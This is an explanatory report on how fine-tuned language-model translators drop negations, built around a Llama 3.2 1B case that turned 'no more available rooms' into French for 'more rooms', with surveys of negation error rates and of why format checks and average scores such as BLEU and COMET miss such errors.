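# Dropped negation in machine translation by fine-tuned language models, and why format-based metrics miss it

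## Negation, translation by language models, and the ways translations are scored

A test set from a 2018 machine translation contest contained a Turkish sentence that a human translator put into English as "Don't run for public office, if you can't take heat from voters." That contest's best system returned "if you can't take criticism from voters, you're a candidate for state duty." Hossain, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *It's not a Non-Issue*, give the pair as an example of an omitted negation. The output is grammatical English on the right subject, and it reverses the advice. In the Turkish, the whole of "don't" sits in the last two letters of the sentence: *aday ol* means "be a candidate" and *aday olma* means "don't be a candidate". (The same ending also turns verbs into nouns, so *aday olma* can mean "being a candidate" elsewhere, which may have something to do with the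 mistake.)

A dropped negation is an error in which the source contains a negation and the translation has nothing that corresponds to it. It is the plainest kind of meaning flip, where a translation affirms what its source denies or denies what its source affirms. Large language models now do much of the best machine translation, but they still make such errors. In one case from 2026, a model fine-tuned to translate turned "no more available rooms" into French for "more rooms". The translations are fluent, so a reader who does not know the source language has little chance of noticing the error, and several of the standard automatic tests are not much better at detecting it.

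### Polarity, cue and scope

Dropping a negation changes a clause's polarity. A clause has positive polarity if it affirms what it describes ("the lift works") and negative polarity if it denies it ("the lift does not work"). When the negation covers the whole clause, the positive and negative versions contradict each other.

A negation cue is whatever marks the denial, such as "not". Its scope is the part of the sentence it applies to, which is not always obvious from the cue's position. "The doctor did not stop the drug because of the rash" can mean that the doctor kept the patient on the drug because of the rash, or that the doctor stopped it for some other reason. Only the scope differs between the two readings, so a translator who keeps the "not" can still get the sentence wrong.

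English has many negation cues. Separate words such as "not", "never", "no", "nobody", "nothing" and "without" are easy to spot. Affixes can also negate, as in "unhappy", "impossible", "disagree" and "fearless". Some languages split the cue in two. French puts *ne* before the verb and a second word after it, and the second word determines the kind of negation: *pas* for plain "not", *jamais* for "never", and *plus* for "no longer" or "no more".

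Words that look affirmative can also express negation. "Hardly" and "few" are near-negatives: "few guests complained" is close to a denial, but adding an article, as in "a few guests complained", removes that sense. Verbs such as "lack", "fail", "refuse" and "prevent" imply a negation without containing one ("the parcel failed to arrive" means it did not arrive). An antonym can also reverse a sentence's meaning, as when "forbidden" replaces "allowed". Hossain and colleagues report a case of this from Lithuanian. The source phrase, which has no negation cue to drop, refers to an acquitting verdict. The human translator wrote "verdict of not guilty", but the system's output had the lawyer asking for a conviction to be lifted.

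### Why cues rarely map one to one

Even the simplest negation takes a different shape in each language.

| Language | "I know" | "I do not know" | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Ich weiß | Ich weiß nicht | a free word follows the verb |
| French | Je sais | Je ne sais pas | two words surround the verb |
| Finnish | Tiedän | En tiedä | a negative verb takes over the personal ending |
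| Lithuanian | Žinau | Nežinau | the verb gains a prefix |
| Turkish | Biliyorum | Bilmiyorum | one letter appears inside the word |

The number of cues varies too. Spanish *no vi a nadie* has two negative words where English "I saw nobody" has one, but both sentences contain a single negation. French speakers often leave out the *ne* in conversation, so *pas* alone marks the negation. The *ne* in *avant qu'il ne parte* ("before he leaves") negates nothing, and *plus* without *ne* usually means "more".

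Sometimes a correct translation has no negation cue. Hossain and colleagues give a Spanish sentence that literally means "the thief was not worried until the police arrived" but can also be translated as "the thief only worried when the police arrived". Languages also differ in how they interpret the scope of negation. According to the same paper, "not X and Y" can mean either "neither X nor Y" or "not both" in English, but only "neither X nor Y" in Hungarian, Russian and Italian.

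All this makes it risky to look for lost negations by counting cues in the source and the translation. Hossain and colleagues had to use a similar method. They trained a detector for English cues, which scored 0.92 on F1 (a measure that combines missed cues and false alarms, with 1 as perfect), but found no reliable detectors for most other languages. For translation into English, they therefore assumed that a cue in the human English version meant a negation in the source, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. They used the same detector on the English source sentences in the contest data and found negation in 9.6 to 20 percent of them, depending on the target language. Earlier counts for online reviews, books and conversation ranged from 23 to 30 percent, so the test sets contained less negation than ordinary text.

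### How a language model becomes a translator

A large language model is a neural network first trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The text covers many languages and includes some documents alongside their translations, so the pretrained model can already translate to some degree. The simplest way to use this ability is prompting, in which the user writes an instruction such as "Translate into French" followed by the source text, and the model generates a continuation.

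Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to copy supplied translations token by token. Developers collect pairs of source texts and translations, then adjust the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network) to make each token of the translation more probable given the source and the tokens before it.

Often, the model next writes its own translations, which are then scored. Training makes the high-scoring translations more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. This is reinforcement learning when an automatic score is used directly as the reward. Preference training is similar, but it uses pairs of translations of the same source, one better and one worse, and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

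*Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the full training of Lumen, a system built at Alibaba on a general model with 14 billion parameters. The team first continued the model's pretraining on text in the relevant languages and subject areas. For SFT, they used mostly sentence pairs, with a smaller share of examples that also specified a tone, a glossary or a file format. They used machine translations where no reliable human translation existed. They filtered the data by language, script and length, and removed pairs that an automatic quality metric scored low.

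The developers then used preference training. Lumen produced eight translations of each source, and another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave each a whole-number score from 0 to 100 for preserved meaning and grammar. The developers paired the best translation with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on, to form four pairs per source. They trained for a wider gap between the two translations in a pair when their scores were further apart. This improved translation but made Lumen worse at following detailed instructions, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro had not scored how well the translations followed them. The developers then trained Lumen to match a larger model's token probabilities on Lumen's own outputs, a method called on-policy distillation.

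Selection can continue after training. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* describes a 2026 University of Amsterdam system that samples several candidate translations and picks one through rounds of comparative voting. So an evaluation method may have shaped the training data, the reward and the final choice of output before anyone evaluates the result.

### Where these systems stand

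The main public comparison of translation systems is the yearly contest of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). The 2025 round covered 60 systems. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports that most participants used language models and usually fine-tuned them. Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall in the human evaluation. *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark*, a set of slides by Dranch (2025), who also co-wrote the findings, reports that older-style neural engines, including Google Translate and DeepL, scored below language models on every task.

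Fine-tuned models of moderate size have since come close to the large general ones. Wang and colleagues gave Lumen 4.60 out of 5 on the 2026 test, against 4.63 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Their judge was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had also supplied the training reward. That would be a reason to discount the score if it stood alone, but the human evaluation supports the same conclusion. LLM Reference's *Best LLM for translation* (2026) lists average ranks across language pairs (lower is better) of 4.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6.8 for Lumen and 8.6 for GPT-5.5. The list does not score newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon.

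A November 2026 comparison in *Hy-MT3*, by Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026), includes some later systems. Scored by another language model and averaged over four benchmarks, the team's own fine-tuned translator got 81.9 out of 100, compared with 83.3 for Claude Opus 5.5, 83.0 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 69.9 for Microsoft Translator. The team also counted errors in 5,000 real-world translations by its previous model and found that 21.2 percent had something left out or added. The new model cut that share by 74 percent, to roughly one translation in eighteen. A dropped "not" would count as an omission, but the team did not count negations separately from other missing material. The team remarks that readers can rarely detect errors of this kind from how fluent a translation is.

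### Five ways of scoring a translation

Format checks automatically test an output's form, including whether it is in the target language, is complete, has a plausible length, repeats itself or carries stray text such as "Here is the translation". A "format-based metric" is a score built only from such checks. Lumen's developers check every output for odd length ratios, broken markup, loops, too little of the target script and passages copied from the source. Wang and colleagues note that a failed check need not mean a translation error. For negation, it matters more that a passed check need not mean a correct translation. Their system keeps any output that passes, and a sentence that has lost its "not" still has the right script, intact markup and nearly the right length.

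Unlike format checks, word-overlap metrics look at content. BLEU counts the words and short runs of words that an output shares with a reference translation, usually a human one, and chrF does much the same with runs of characters. Like format checks, they can miss a dropped negation, because a negation cue is often one short word and everything around it can still match. They also depend on the reference being right. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, examined WMT's human error annotations for 2022 to 2024 and found at least one marked error in 19 to 87 percent of reference segments, depending on the language pair. For 2026, WMT (2026) specified references made from machine output that humans had post-edited or that an automatic process had selected and reviewed.

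Learned metrics, such as COMET, xCOMET and MetricX, are neural models that score a translation, usually using the source, a reference or both. Developers train most of them on human ratings. Some versions compare the output with the source alone, a task called quality estimation. In principle, a learned metric can detect that two sentences with nearly the same words mean opposite things, but whether it does depends on what its training ratings contained.

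In human annotation, people, preferably professionals who know both languages, read the source and the translation and either give a score or mark the errors and their severity. WMT bases its official rankings on these judgements, which can differ considerably from automatic scores. In 2025, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first by automatic scores in all but one language pair, but Kocmi and colleagues report that human annotators placed it considerably lower than the top systems. The organisers had already warned in the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that automatic rankings may favour systems that use a metric to choose among their own candidate outputs.

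LLM judges are language models prompted to assess translations in place of human annotators. A judge can return a single number, as in Lumen's training, or a list of errors with the type and severity of each, as with TransRubric, the Hunyuan team's judge. It can also answer a narrow question, such as whether the translation negates what the source negates.

WMT ranks automatic scorers by how well they agree with human scores, both on single segments and on the ordering of whole systems. In the 2026 results that *Hy-MT3* reproduces, the best LLM judges reach about 0.83 on the average of the two measures. The character-overlap metric chrF gets 0.75, slightly ahead of the 2022 version of COMET at 0.74 and well ahead of the largest xCOMET at 0.68. References made from edited machine output may partly explain chrF's unexpectedly high rank, since they probably share more wording with the translations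 being scored. These figures average over every kind of error in the test texts, so a scorer could do well on them and still give a nearly perfect score to a sentence whose only fault is a missing "not".

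## A documented case: "no more rooms" becomes "more rooms"

*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun et al., 2026) includes the "more rooms" translation as one of three examples of how fine-tuned translation models fail. The paper is mainly about a new way of fine-tuning language models, tested on both programming and translation. It discusses negation only for this sentence, but it gives four models' translations of the sentence and their average scores on the test set it came from.

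### The experiment

All four models are versions of Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta. Its model card, *Llama 3.2 1B* (2024), lists 1.23 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as Lumen has, and includes French among eight officially supported languages.

The team left one copy of the model unchanged (the base model) and fine-tuned others with SFT, reinforcement learning with BLEU as the reward, or the team's own method, energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT). EBFT rewards an output when its internal representation in a frozen copy of the model resembles that of the reference translation. Each run made two passes through the training data. In some extra runs, the first pass was SFT and the second was BLEU training or EBFT.

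The training data was 100,000 examples from ALMA, a collection of human translations. Xu, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *A Paradigm Shift in Machine Translation*, assembled it from old WMT test sets and the multilingual benchmark Flores-200. They counted about 58,700 training pairs, so the 100,000 examples presumably include many pairs twice, once in each direction. The dataset page, *ALMA-Human-Parallel* (haoranxu), lists English paired with Czech, German, Icelandic, Russian and Chinese. The dataset has no French, so the models' French came from Llama's original training, and fine-tuning could affect it only indirectly.

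Jelassi and colleagues tested the models on three sets of texts. WMT'22 contains news and general writing, and OpenSubtitles contains short, informal film and television dialogue. The rooms sentence comes from the third set, *MTNT*. Michel and Neubig (2018) built it by collecting Reddit comments full of typos, slang and missing words and commissioning professional translations. The English–French test portion has 1,020 sentences.

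The rooms sentence comes from a set of noisy text but contains no typos or slang, so noisy input does not explain the error. Michel and Neubig selected whole comments before splitting them into sentences, which means a noisy comment could contribute an ordinary sentence.

### Four translations of one sentence

The source sentence is "Then there are no more available rooms." The human reference translation is *Il n'y a plus de chambres disponibles* ("There are no more rooms available").

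| Model | First line of the output | In English | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Il n'y a plus d'espaces disponibles. | There are no more spaces available. | Spanish and Italian versions, then further text |
| SFT | Puis il n'y a plus d'offres de chambres. | Then there are no more offers of rooms. | nothing |
| BLEU-trained | Puis il y a plus de chambres. | Then there are more rooms. | "Therefore, there are more rooms" in Portuguese, twice |
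| EBFT | Puis il n'y a plus d'espaces disponibles. | Then there are no more spaces available. | nothing |

None of the four translations is very good. Jelassi and colleagues call the SFT version a weaker paraphrase, though "spaces" in their own method's version is not much closer to "rooms". But three still convey that nothing is left. The BLEU-trained model's version omits the word for "available" and, more importantly, the *n'* before *y a*, which is the only difference between *il n'y a plus de chambres* ("there are no more rooms") and *il y a plus de chambres* ("there are more rooms").

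The outputs differ in form as well as in meaning, and the two do not go together:

| | Negation kept | Negation lost |
|---|---|---|
| **One French sentence, nothing else** | SFT, EBFT | (none) |
| **A French sentence and unwanted text** | Base model | BLEU-trained |

A format check can tell the two rows apart but not the two columns. It would reject the false translation here only because Portuguese text follows it, and it would reject the base model's correct translation for the same kind of reason.

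A developer who noticed the extra languages might keep only the first line of each output. This would make the base model's translation usable. It would also move the BLEU-trained model's output into the empty cell of the table, leaving a complete, grammatical French sentence of plausible length that means the opposite of the source. All four outputs would then pass the format check. Trimming would also remove the Portuguese, which is the best evidence that the French sentence is wrong.

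### Why the French alone is ambiguous

In formal written French, *ne* (*n'* before a vowel) distinguishes *plus* meaning "no more" from *plus* meaning "more". *Socioeconomic Dependencies of Linguistic Patterns in Twitter* (2018), a study of French tweets, describes *ne* as obligatory in standard writing. *QFrBLiMP* (2025), a test of language models' grammar in Quebec French, also treats the two-part negation as a formal requirement. By that standard, *il y a plus de chambres* can only mean "there are more rooms".

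In everyday speech, however, French speakers often drop *ne*. Meisner (2010), in *A Corpus Analysis of Intra- and Extralinguistic Factors triggering ne-Deletion*, examined 2,432 negations in recordings of French speakers in France and found that 71 percent lacked *ne*. The figure was 70 percent when the subject was *il*, as in *il y a*. The rate varies widely with place and setting. Earlier studies that Meisner summarises found that speakers kept *ne* in 0.5 percent of negations in Montreal and 72.5 percent on French radio. For many speakers, then, *il y a plus de chambres* is an ordinary way to say that there are no rooms left.

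In conversation, pronunciation often distinguishes the two meanings of *plus*, which look identical in writing. Gymglish's *The pronunciation of plus*, a page for language learners, translates *On veut plus de devoirs à l'école* as "We want more homework at school" when the final *s* is pronounced, and as "We don't want any more homework at school" when it is silent. But a silent *s* is not always negative. *Prononciation de plus*, from Quebec's language office (OQLF), recommends it for the negative sense and also for "more" before a consonant, as in *plus souvent* ("more often").

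A reader who knows that there used to be rooms still cannot tell which meaning is right. *Plus in the French negative system* treats negative *plus* as carrying a presupposition, something a sentence takes for granted. "There are no more rooms" takes for granted that there were rooms before, but "there are more rooms" usually does too.

Casual French can be appropriate in a translation of a Reddit comment. Michel and Neubig list *j'aime pas*, for *je n'aime pas* ("I don't like"), among the nonstandard usages they found on the site. Someone judging only the French line could reasonably call it correct but informal.

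The Portuguese makes that hard to maintain. The BLEU-trained model continued with *Portanto, existem mais quartos*, which means "Therefore, there are more rooms". Saying that there were none left would require *não* before the verb, which Portuguese speakers cannot drop here as French speakers drop *ne*. The base model's extra lines do contain the equivalent words, *no* in the Spanish *No hay mas habitaciones disponibles* and *non* in the Italian *Non ci sono più stanze disponibili*.

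This evidence is strong but not conclusive. The model wrote its French line before the Portuguese, so the Portuguese may be a translation of the French rather than of the English. The extra lines are also unreliable as translations. In another of the paper's examples, the same model wrote *printemps* ("spring") in French and *verão* ("summer") in Portuguese. Still, both Portuguese lines about the rooms are affirmative, and the other three models all included the *n'*. A meaning flip is therefore much more likely than casual French, and Jelassi and colleagues classify the error as a meaning flip. Even if the line were casual French, it would mislead anyone who read it as standard written French.

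### Failures that a format check can detect

In the paper's other two translation examples, the models' outputs differ mainly in form. One source sentence is "TIL Tigers will take revenge on those who have done wrong to them" ("TIL" is internet shorthand for "today I learned"). The base model repeated the English many times under headings such as "Spanish:". The SFT model also stayed in English, adding only "that the" after "TIL". The BLEU-trained model produced a reasonable French sentence, then two Portuguese versions, one labelled *Português-Celta* ("Celtic Portuguese", which is not a language). EBFT returned a single, slightly clumsy French sentence that left "TIL" untranslated.

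A language detector would catch the two English outputs, and a length check would catch the BLEU-trained model's extra lines. Trimming those lines leaves an adequate statement about tigers because the first sentence is right, but the same repair leaves a false statement in the example about rooms.

The third source sentence is "What a way for spring training to end", about baseball's pre-season. The BLEU-trained model wrote the French for "It was a marvellous end of spring", then began listing Portuguese versions and stopped partway through a word. Jelassi and colleagues classify this as truncation, although the French had already left out the reference to baseball. Even when people choose examples by hand, they can easily mistake a tidy output for a faithful one. The paper labels EBFT's output "clean/on-task", but it begins *Quel bonheur* ("What happiness"), while the English could just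 as easily be a complaint.

Some failures of form also lower average scores so much that the problem is obvious. Xu and colleagues found that an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, often did not translate at all when asked in English. In one case, it responded to a request for a Russian translation with a stock message about closing an off-topic question. Its BLEU score for English to Czech was 0.87 out of 100, but rose to 20.80 when the researchers wrote the instruction in Czech.

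### The average scores

The scores from Jelassi and colleagues do not indicate a problem with the rooms sentence. The table shows results for greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. Both metrics have a maximum score of 1.

| Model | MTNT, BLEU | MTNT, COMET | WMT'22, COMET | OpenSubtitles, COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.073 | 0.627 | 0.649 | 0.658 |
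| SFT | 0.152 | 0.703 | 0.747 | 0.701 |
| BLEU-trained | 0.202 | 0.705 | 0.704 | 0.684 |
| EBFT | 0.212 | 0.737 | 0.740 | 0.700 |

On MTNT, the BLEU-trained model scored a third higher than the SFT model on BLEU and was level with it on COMET. Someone choosing between them on these scores would pick the model that turned "no more rooms" into "more rooms" over the one that kept the negation. BLEU training also scored well in the extra runs, reaching 0.217 after a pass of SFT, the highest greedy BLEU score of any model on MTNT.

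An average score is unlikely to reveal one bad sentence. In a set of 1,020 sentences, giving one of them a COMET score of 0 instead of 0.8 lowers the average by less than 0.001. Ten such sentences would lower it by about 0.008, which is a quarter of EBFT's lead over SFT on MTNT. The drop would be even smaller if COMET gave the reversed sentences scores above 0. A model could reverse several statements about rooms, doses or deadlines and still score higher than another model if its other translations were slightly better.

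### How far one example goes

Jelassi and colleagues invented EBFT, the method that does best in the rooms example, and they chose the example themselves. They did not count dropped negations for any of the models. They write in their appendix that EBFT "reliably" identifies dropped negation in the examples shown, but only one of those translation examples depends on a negation. In their announcement, *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026), they promote EBFT's lead over SFT and BLEU training on MTNT. EBFT did lead on that test set, but without the preliminary pass of SFT, it was slightly behind SFT on the other two.

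The model was also small and, by current standards, poor at translation. Its SFT version scored 0.747 on COMET on WMT'22. In 2023, Xu and colleagues had already averaged about 0.84 into English and 0.86 out of English with a 7-billion-parameter model on much the same test sentences. Even if someone had measured how often the model dropped negations, the rate for such a weak model would not apply to Lumen or GPT-5.5.

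The base model kept the negation and its BLEU-trained version dropped it, but this doesn't establish that the BLEU reward caused the error. The paper gives only one output per model for this sentence, and a language model can translate the same sentence differently each time it samples. Separating an effect of training from chance would have required sampling many translations of many negated sentences, before and after fine-tuning, and counting how often the models kept the negation.

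## Kinds of negation error and how often they occur

Hossain and colleagues sort negation errors into four kinds. They illustrate omission with the Turkish advice about running for office, and reversal with the Lithuanian acquittal that was translated as a conviction.

A system can also make a scope error, keeping the cue but attaching it to the wrong part of the sentence. Hossain and colleagues give the Finnish example *Viimeinen tuomio ei ole syy*, which a human translated as "The reason is not the Last Judgment" and a system as "The last judgment is not the reason". The example is not very convincing, since both translations deny much the same thing and the system kept the Finnish word order. *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* (Tang, Rönchen and colleagues, 2021) has a clearer example, a Chinese phrase that reads "a week no meet" word for word and describes someone who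 stays out of sight for a week. The system wrote "no one could meet for a week", which moves the negation from the verb to the subject.

Sometimes a translation keeps the negation but negates the wrong thing. A human translator of a German news report wrote "No exchange of personal data occurred", while the best system of 2018 wrote "There was no exchange of personnel". That mistake preserves the polarity, but a similar one can reverse the meaning. In another example from Tang and colleagues, the English "spare no expense" was translated into Chinese as "not spend money to buy". The Chinese contains a negation cue, so anyone who only counted cues would accept it.

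The examples of the next two kinds of error are invented. A system can mistranslate the cue, turning one kind of negation into another. For example, it might translate "There are no more rooms" as *Il n'y a pas de chambres* ("There are no rooms"), which loses the implication that there used to be some. A system can also add a negation, as in translating "The pool is open" as *La piscine n'est pas ouverte* ("The pool is not open"). Hossain and colleagues do not list added negations, but Fancellu and Webber counted them in 2015, along with deletions and misplaced cues, in the statistical systems that came before neural ones.

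### Quality loss in the 2018 and 2019 contests

Hossain and colleagues studied the systems in WMT's 2018 and 2019 news translation contests, across 17 translation directions, all into or out of English. Human annotators had scored the translations from 0 to 100, and the scores were standardized so that 0 is an annotator's average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. For each direction, the team compared the best system's score on negated sentences with its score on all sentences.

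Negated sentences scored lower in 12 of the 20 comparisons (three directions appear in both years). The paper's headline figure is a quality reduction of more than 60 percent, found for Turkish in both directions and for Lithuanian into English. These percentages are hard to interpret because zero on this scale means average quality, so a small change looks enormous when the score was already close to zero. Turkish into English fell from 0.045 to 0.014, which is 69 percent but only 0.031 of a standard deviation. English into Turkish fell by a similar percentage, from 0.277 to 0.094, but that drop is about six times as large. In some other directions, negated sentences scored slightly higher. Finnish into English, for example, rose by 0.070 in 2018.

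Negated sentences were also slightly longer on average, which could have lowered their scores. The team repeated the comparison with sentences of typical length and got much the same results. Systems also ranked differently when only negated sentences counted. Among 13 systems translating Russian into English in 2019, one fell from sixth place to last, and another rose from ninth to third.

A negated sentence can score low for reasons other than the negation. Hossain and colleagues therefore read English translations of 1,308 negated sentences from five languages and marked those with a glaring error of meaning related to the negation.

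| Source language | Usual way of negating a clause | Negated sentences | With a negation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | suffix inside the verb | 460 | 17.2% |
| Lithuanian | prefix on the verb | 164 | 11.0% |
| Russian | separate word | 218 | 8.3% |
| German | separate word | 281 | 7.5% |
| Finnish | negative verb | 185 | 2.7% |

The overall rate of negation errors was about 11 percent. The rate of dropped negations must have been lower, because that figure covers every kind of negation error and the team notes that outright contradictions of the reference translation were rare.

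The team attributes the differences between languages to grammar. They gave each language up to four points for how closely its negation resembles that of English, and apart from Finnish, the languages with more points had fewer errors. Turkish got one point and German three. The Turkish negative suffix is hard to spot because its form varies and other endings usually follow it. Finnish got only 1.5 points, but the team found an obvious negation cue, usually a form of the negative verb, in 175 of the 185 Finnish source sentences. Obvious cues also seem to have helped in German, where only one of 46 sentences with *kein* ("no", as in "no rooms") had a negation error and most errors involved *nicht* ("not") with a verb. Five languages are too few to rule out other explanations, such as differences in the amount of training data.

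### Dropped cues in early neural systems

Tang and colleagues trained their own English–German systems on 5.9 million sentence pairs and their own English–Chinese systems on 24.7 million. For English to German, they compared recurrent, convolutional and Transformer neural networks. The Transformer is the design behind today's language models.

In an automatic test, each system assigned probabilities to a correct reference translation and to a copy with one negation deleted or inserted. The Transformer did best on German, preferring the correct version in 93.2 to 99.8 percent of cases, depending on the type of change. On Chinese, it preferred the correct version 99.0 percent of the time when a negation was inserted, but 92.1 percent when one was deleted. The German results were also worse for deletions. This suggests that systems are more likely to drop negations than to add them, though choosing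 between two given sentences differs from writing one.

The researchers then checked the Transformer's own translations by hand. They used a random selection of negated sentences for German, and sentences from four Sherlock Holmes stories in which linguists had marked every negation cue and its scope for Chinese. They accepted a translation if it rendered the negation correctly, with or without a cue.

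| Direction | Negations checked (approx.) | Correct | Part of the correct share that has no cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 280 | 95.7% | 2.9 points |
| German to English | 250 | 94.8% | 2.0 points |
| English to Chinese | 440 | 93.4% | 3.4 points |
| Chinese to English | 560 | 91.7% | 11.6 points |

In three of the four directions, the most common error was under-translation, the team's term for leaving a cue out. The exception was German to English, where the system dropped no cues but more often mistranslated the word being negated. Misplaced cues made up less than 1 percent in every direction. Fancellu and Webber had found that misplaced cues were the most common problem in older statistical systems. Neural systems order words much better, so the typical negation error changed from misplacing the cue to omitting it.

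Some of the dropped cues were inside Chinese idioms. In one sentence, *bu xing* ("not fortunate", meaning "unfortunately") became "fortunately". The system processed many idioms as single units. When the researchers split them into separate characters, the system recovered the "no" in an idiom about groaning without being ill, but not the second "not" in a phrase meaning "neither tall nor short".

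Tang and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the network by estimating how much information passed from each source cue to the part of the system that produces the translation. They found that this amount had almost no relationship to whether the system dropped the cue.

The training data offered a more promising explanation. Using a short list of negative words, the team estimated that 17.4 percent of the Chinese–English pairs had a negative word on one side only, nearly always the Chinese side. Many of these are good translations that express the negation in another way, such as "spend" for "not spare". But a system trained on them may learn to omit a Chinese "not" even when nothing else in the English expresses the negation. The estimate is rough, since the word list misclassified 30 of the 100 pairs that the researchers checked. One cause was *nan fei* ("South Africa"), which contains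 a character that can mean "not". The team suggested removing mismatched pairs but did not test whether that would help.

### Why earlier studies disagreed

Before 2021, researchers disagreed about whether neural systems had a problem with negation. Bentivogli and colleagues reported in 2016 that it was still a challenge, while Bojar and colleagues found almost no mistakes in 2018. Tang and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to what each group counted. Bentivogli's group looked at where systems placed *nicht* in German sentences, which depends on what the speaker means to deny. Tang and colleagues also marked a translation wrong if it preserved the cue but not the negated word or the scope, and they suspect that this explains some of the gap between their results and the 2018 results.

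Sample size explains the other part of the difference. Bojar's group tested 130 negated sentences (61 for Czech, 36 for German and 33 for Polish) and found two errors, both in Czech. The perfect score on 36 German sentences is compatible with the 95.7 percent of 2021, because a system with an error rate of 4.3 percent would get all 36 right about one time in five. Both earlier groups also found that neural systems handled negation better than statistical ones.

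### Test suites since 2024

Those systems were far weaker than current ones. Later figures come mostly from test suites, which are sets of sentences that linguists write or choose to test particular points of grammar. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) has run a large test suite at several WMT contests. Hand-written rules mark predictable translations as right or wrong, and linguists judge the rest.

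*Investigating the Linguistic Performance of Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Manakhimova, Macketanz and colleagues, 2024) used this suite to test 21 English–German systems. Of the 4,219 sentences that counted towards the scores, 19 tested negation.

| Negation sentences correct | General language models | Other systems |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 19 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4, Llama 3 70B | TranssionMT and three anonymous online services, among others |
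| 18 of 19 | (none) | Tower-70B, one anonymous online service, IKUN |
| 17 of 19 | Command R+ | four systems, including two of the weakest overall |
| 16 of 19 | Aya 23 | (none) |

Ten systems translated all 19 negation items correctly, according to the paper's results table (the text gives 14 systems). The average was 90.2 percent, but Mistral Large lowered it by returning nothing for most of the suite. Without Mistral, it was about 94 percent. Negation was one of the easiest categories. A small system called MSLC got 17 of the 19 right, although it translated only 43 percent of the whole suite correctly. General language models and dedicated translation systems did about equally well.

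With only 19 sentences, though, each counts for more than five percentage points, and even a perfect score is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 15 percent. The suite also cannot show progress. When Manakhimova and colleagues compared four systems over several years on 18 of the negation sentences, every score was 17 or 18.

There is no comparable figure for 2025. *Fine-Grained Evaluation of English-Russian MT in 2025* (Manakhimova, Kulinovskaya et al., 2025) tested ten leading systems on 465 sentences in 13 categories, none of which was negation. WMT invited test suites again for its October 2026 conference because a seriously misleading translation can be "hidden in the average" of a general evaluation. No negation scores from that round seem to be available yet.

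The 2024 scores may be out of date. In a human evaluation for *North Small Translate* (2026), Cohere found that the 2024 general WMT test texts were "nearly solved" for widely used languages and much easier than the 2026 texts. A perfect score on short test sentences from that period is weak evidence of how today's systems differ.

### The 2026 baseline

The most useful recent figures come from a study of how language models represent negation internally. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues, October 2026) first measured how often the models translate negation correctly. It tested six open models with between 1 and 12 billion parameters: three sizes of Gemma 3, Qwen3 4B, Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. All had general instruction training, but none was a specialist translation model. Each received a plain instruction to translate and used greedy decoding.

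The first dataset pairs short sentences that differ only in polarity, such as "She is at the store" and "She is not at the store". The translations were checked for negation cues with a set of rules. The table gives results on the final test set, for which each model translated 100 negated and 100 affirmative sentences per source language.

| Direction | Negated sentences still negated | Affirmative sentences still affirmative |
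|---|---|---|
| English to Vietnamese | 96 to 100 | 99 |
| Vietnamese to English | 97 to 99 | 100 |
| French to English | 99 to 100 | 100 |
| Chinese to English | 89 to 97 | 100 |

The Chinese figures overstate the errors because the rules missed translations such as "unclear" for "not clear" and "dissatisfied" for "not satisfied". In a separate set of Chinese sentences, Nguyen and colleagues checked all 49 translations that had failed and found that 44 expressed the negation with a prefix or an opposite word. That leaves five possible errors in 600 translations. For the other three source languages, the six models together lost at most 15 of 1,800 negations, or 0.8 percent.

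Added negations were even rarer. The rules flagged one affirmative English sentence for each of the six models and none in the other languages. Because the count was the same for every model, a single awkward sentence or a fault in the rules is a more likely explanation than six separate mistakes.

The second dataset is closer to real text. The team took sentences from Flores-200 and had a language model write versions with the opposite polarity. For example, a sentence about a man who testified by video link also has a version in which he did not. They kept 216 sentences that worked in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. An LLM judge, GPT-5.6-Terra, classified the main clause of each translation as affirmative or negated.

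All six models preserved polarity in at least 97 percent of sentences translated from English and at least 93 percent of those translated into English. The rate was slightly lower for negated sentences than for affirmative ones. These are minimum estimates because the judge's "unclear" and "missing" verdicts counted as failures, including cases where a model had not translated the main clause at all.

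Even the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, kept 298 of 300 negations when translating simple sentences from English, Vietnamese and French. It is about the size of the Llama model in the rooms example, so small size alone is a poor explanation for *il y a plus de chambres*.

Roughly a quarter of sentences in ordinary writing contain a negation, so even a model that drops only 1 percent of negations would make two or three such errors per thousand sentences.

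### What the rates leave out

The 2026 sentences are easier than ordinary text. Nguyen and colleagues wanted clean contrasts, so they used only the plainest cue in each language. For the short French sentences, they used *ne ... pas* but not *jamais*, *rien* or *plus*, deliberately excluding the construction in the rooms example. From Flores-200, they took negated sentences with "not" or "n't" and left out those with "never" or "nothing". They also did not study affixes such as "un-" or verbs that imply negation, such as "fail" and "lack".

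The team also discarded sentences that would be awkward to translate: those longer than 30 English words, those with verbs like "think" (the "not" in "I don't think he left" applies to "left"), and those whose negation was ambiguous in scope. Of 795 candidates, 216 remained. This filtering suits a study of how models represent negation, but it probably makes the error rate lower than it would be in a contract or a patient leaflet.

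None of these studies gives a negation error rate for noisy text. They used news, detective stories, Flores-200 and sentences written for the studies, whereas the rooms sentence came from a set of Reddit comments. However, Hossain and colleagues noticed that negation errors were common in figurative expressions, which are frequent in informal writing.

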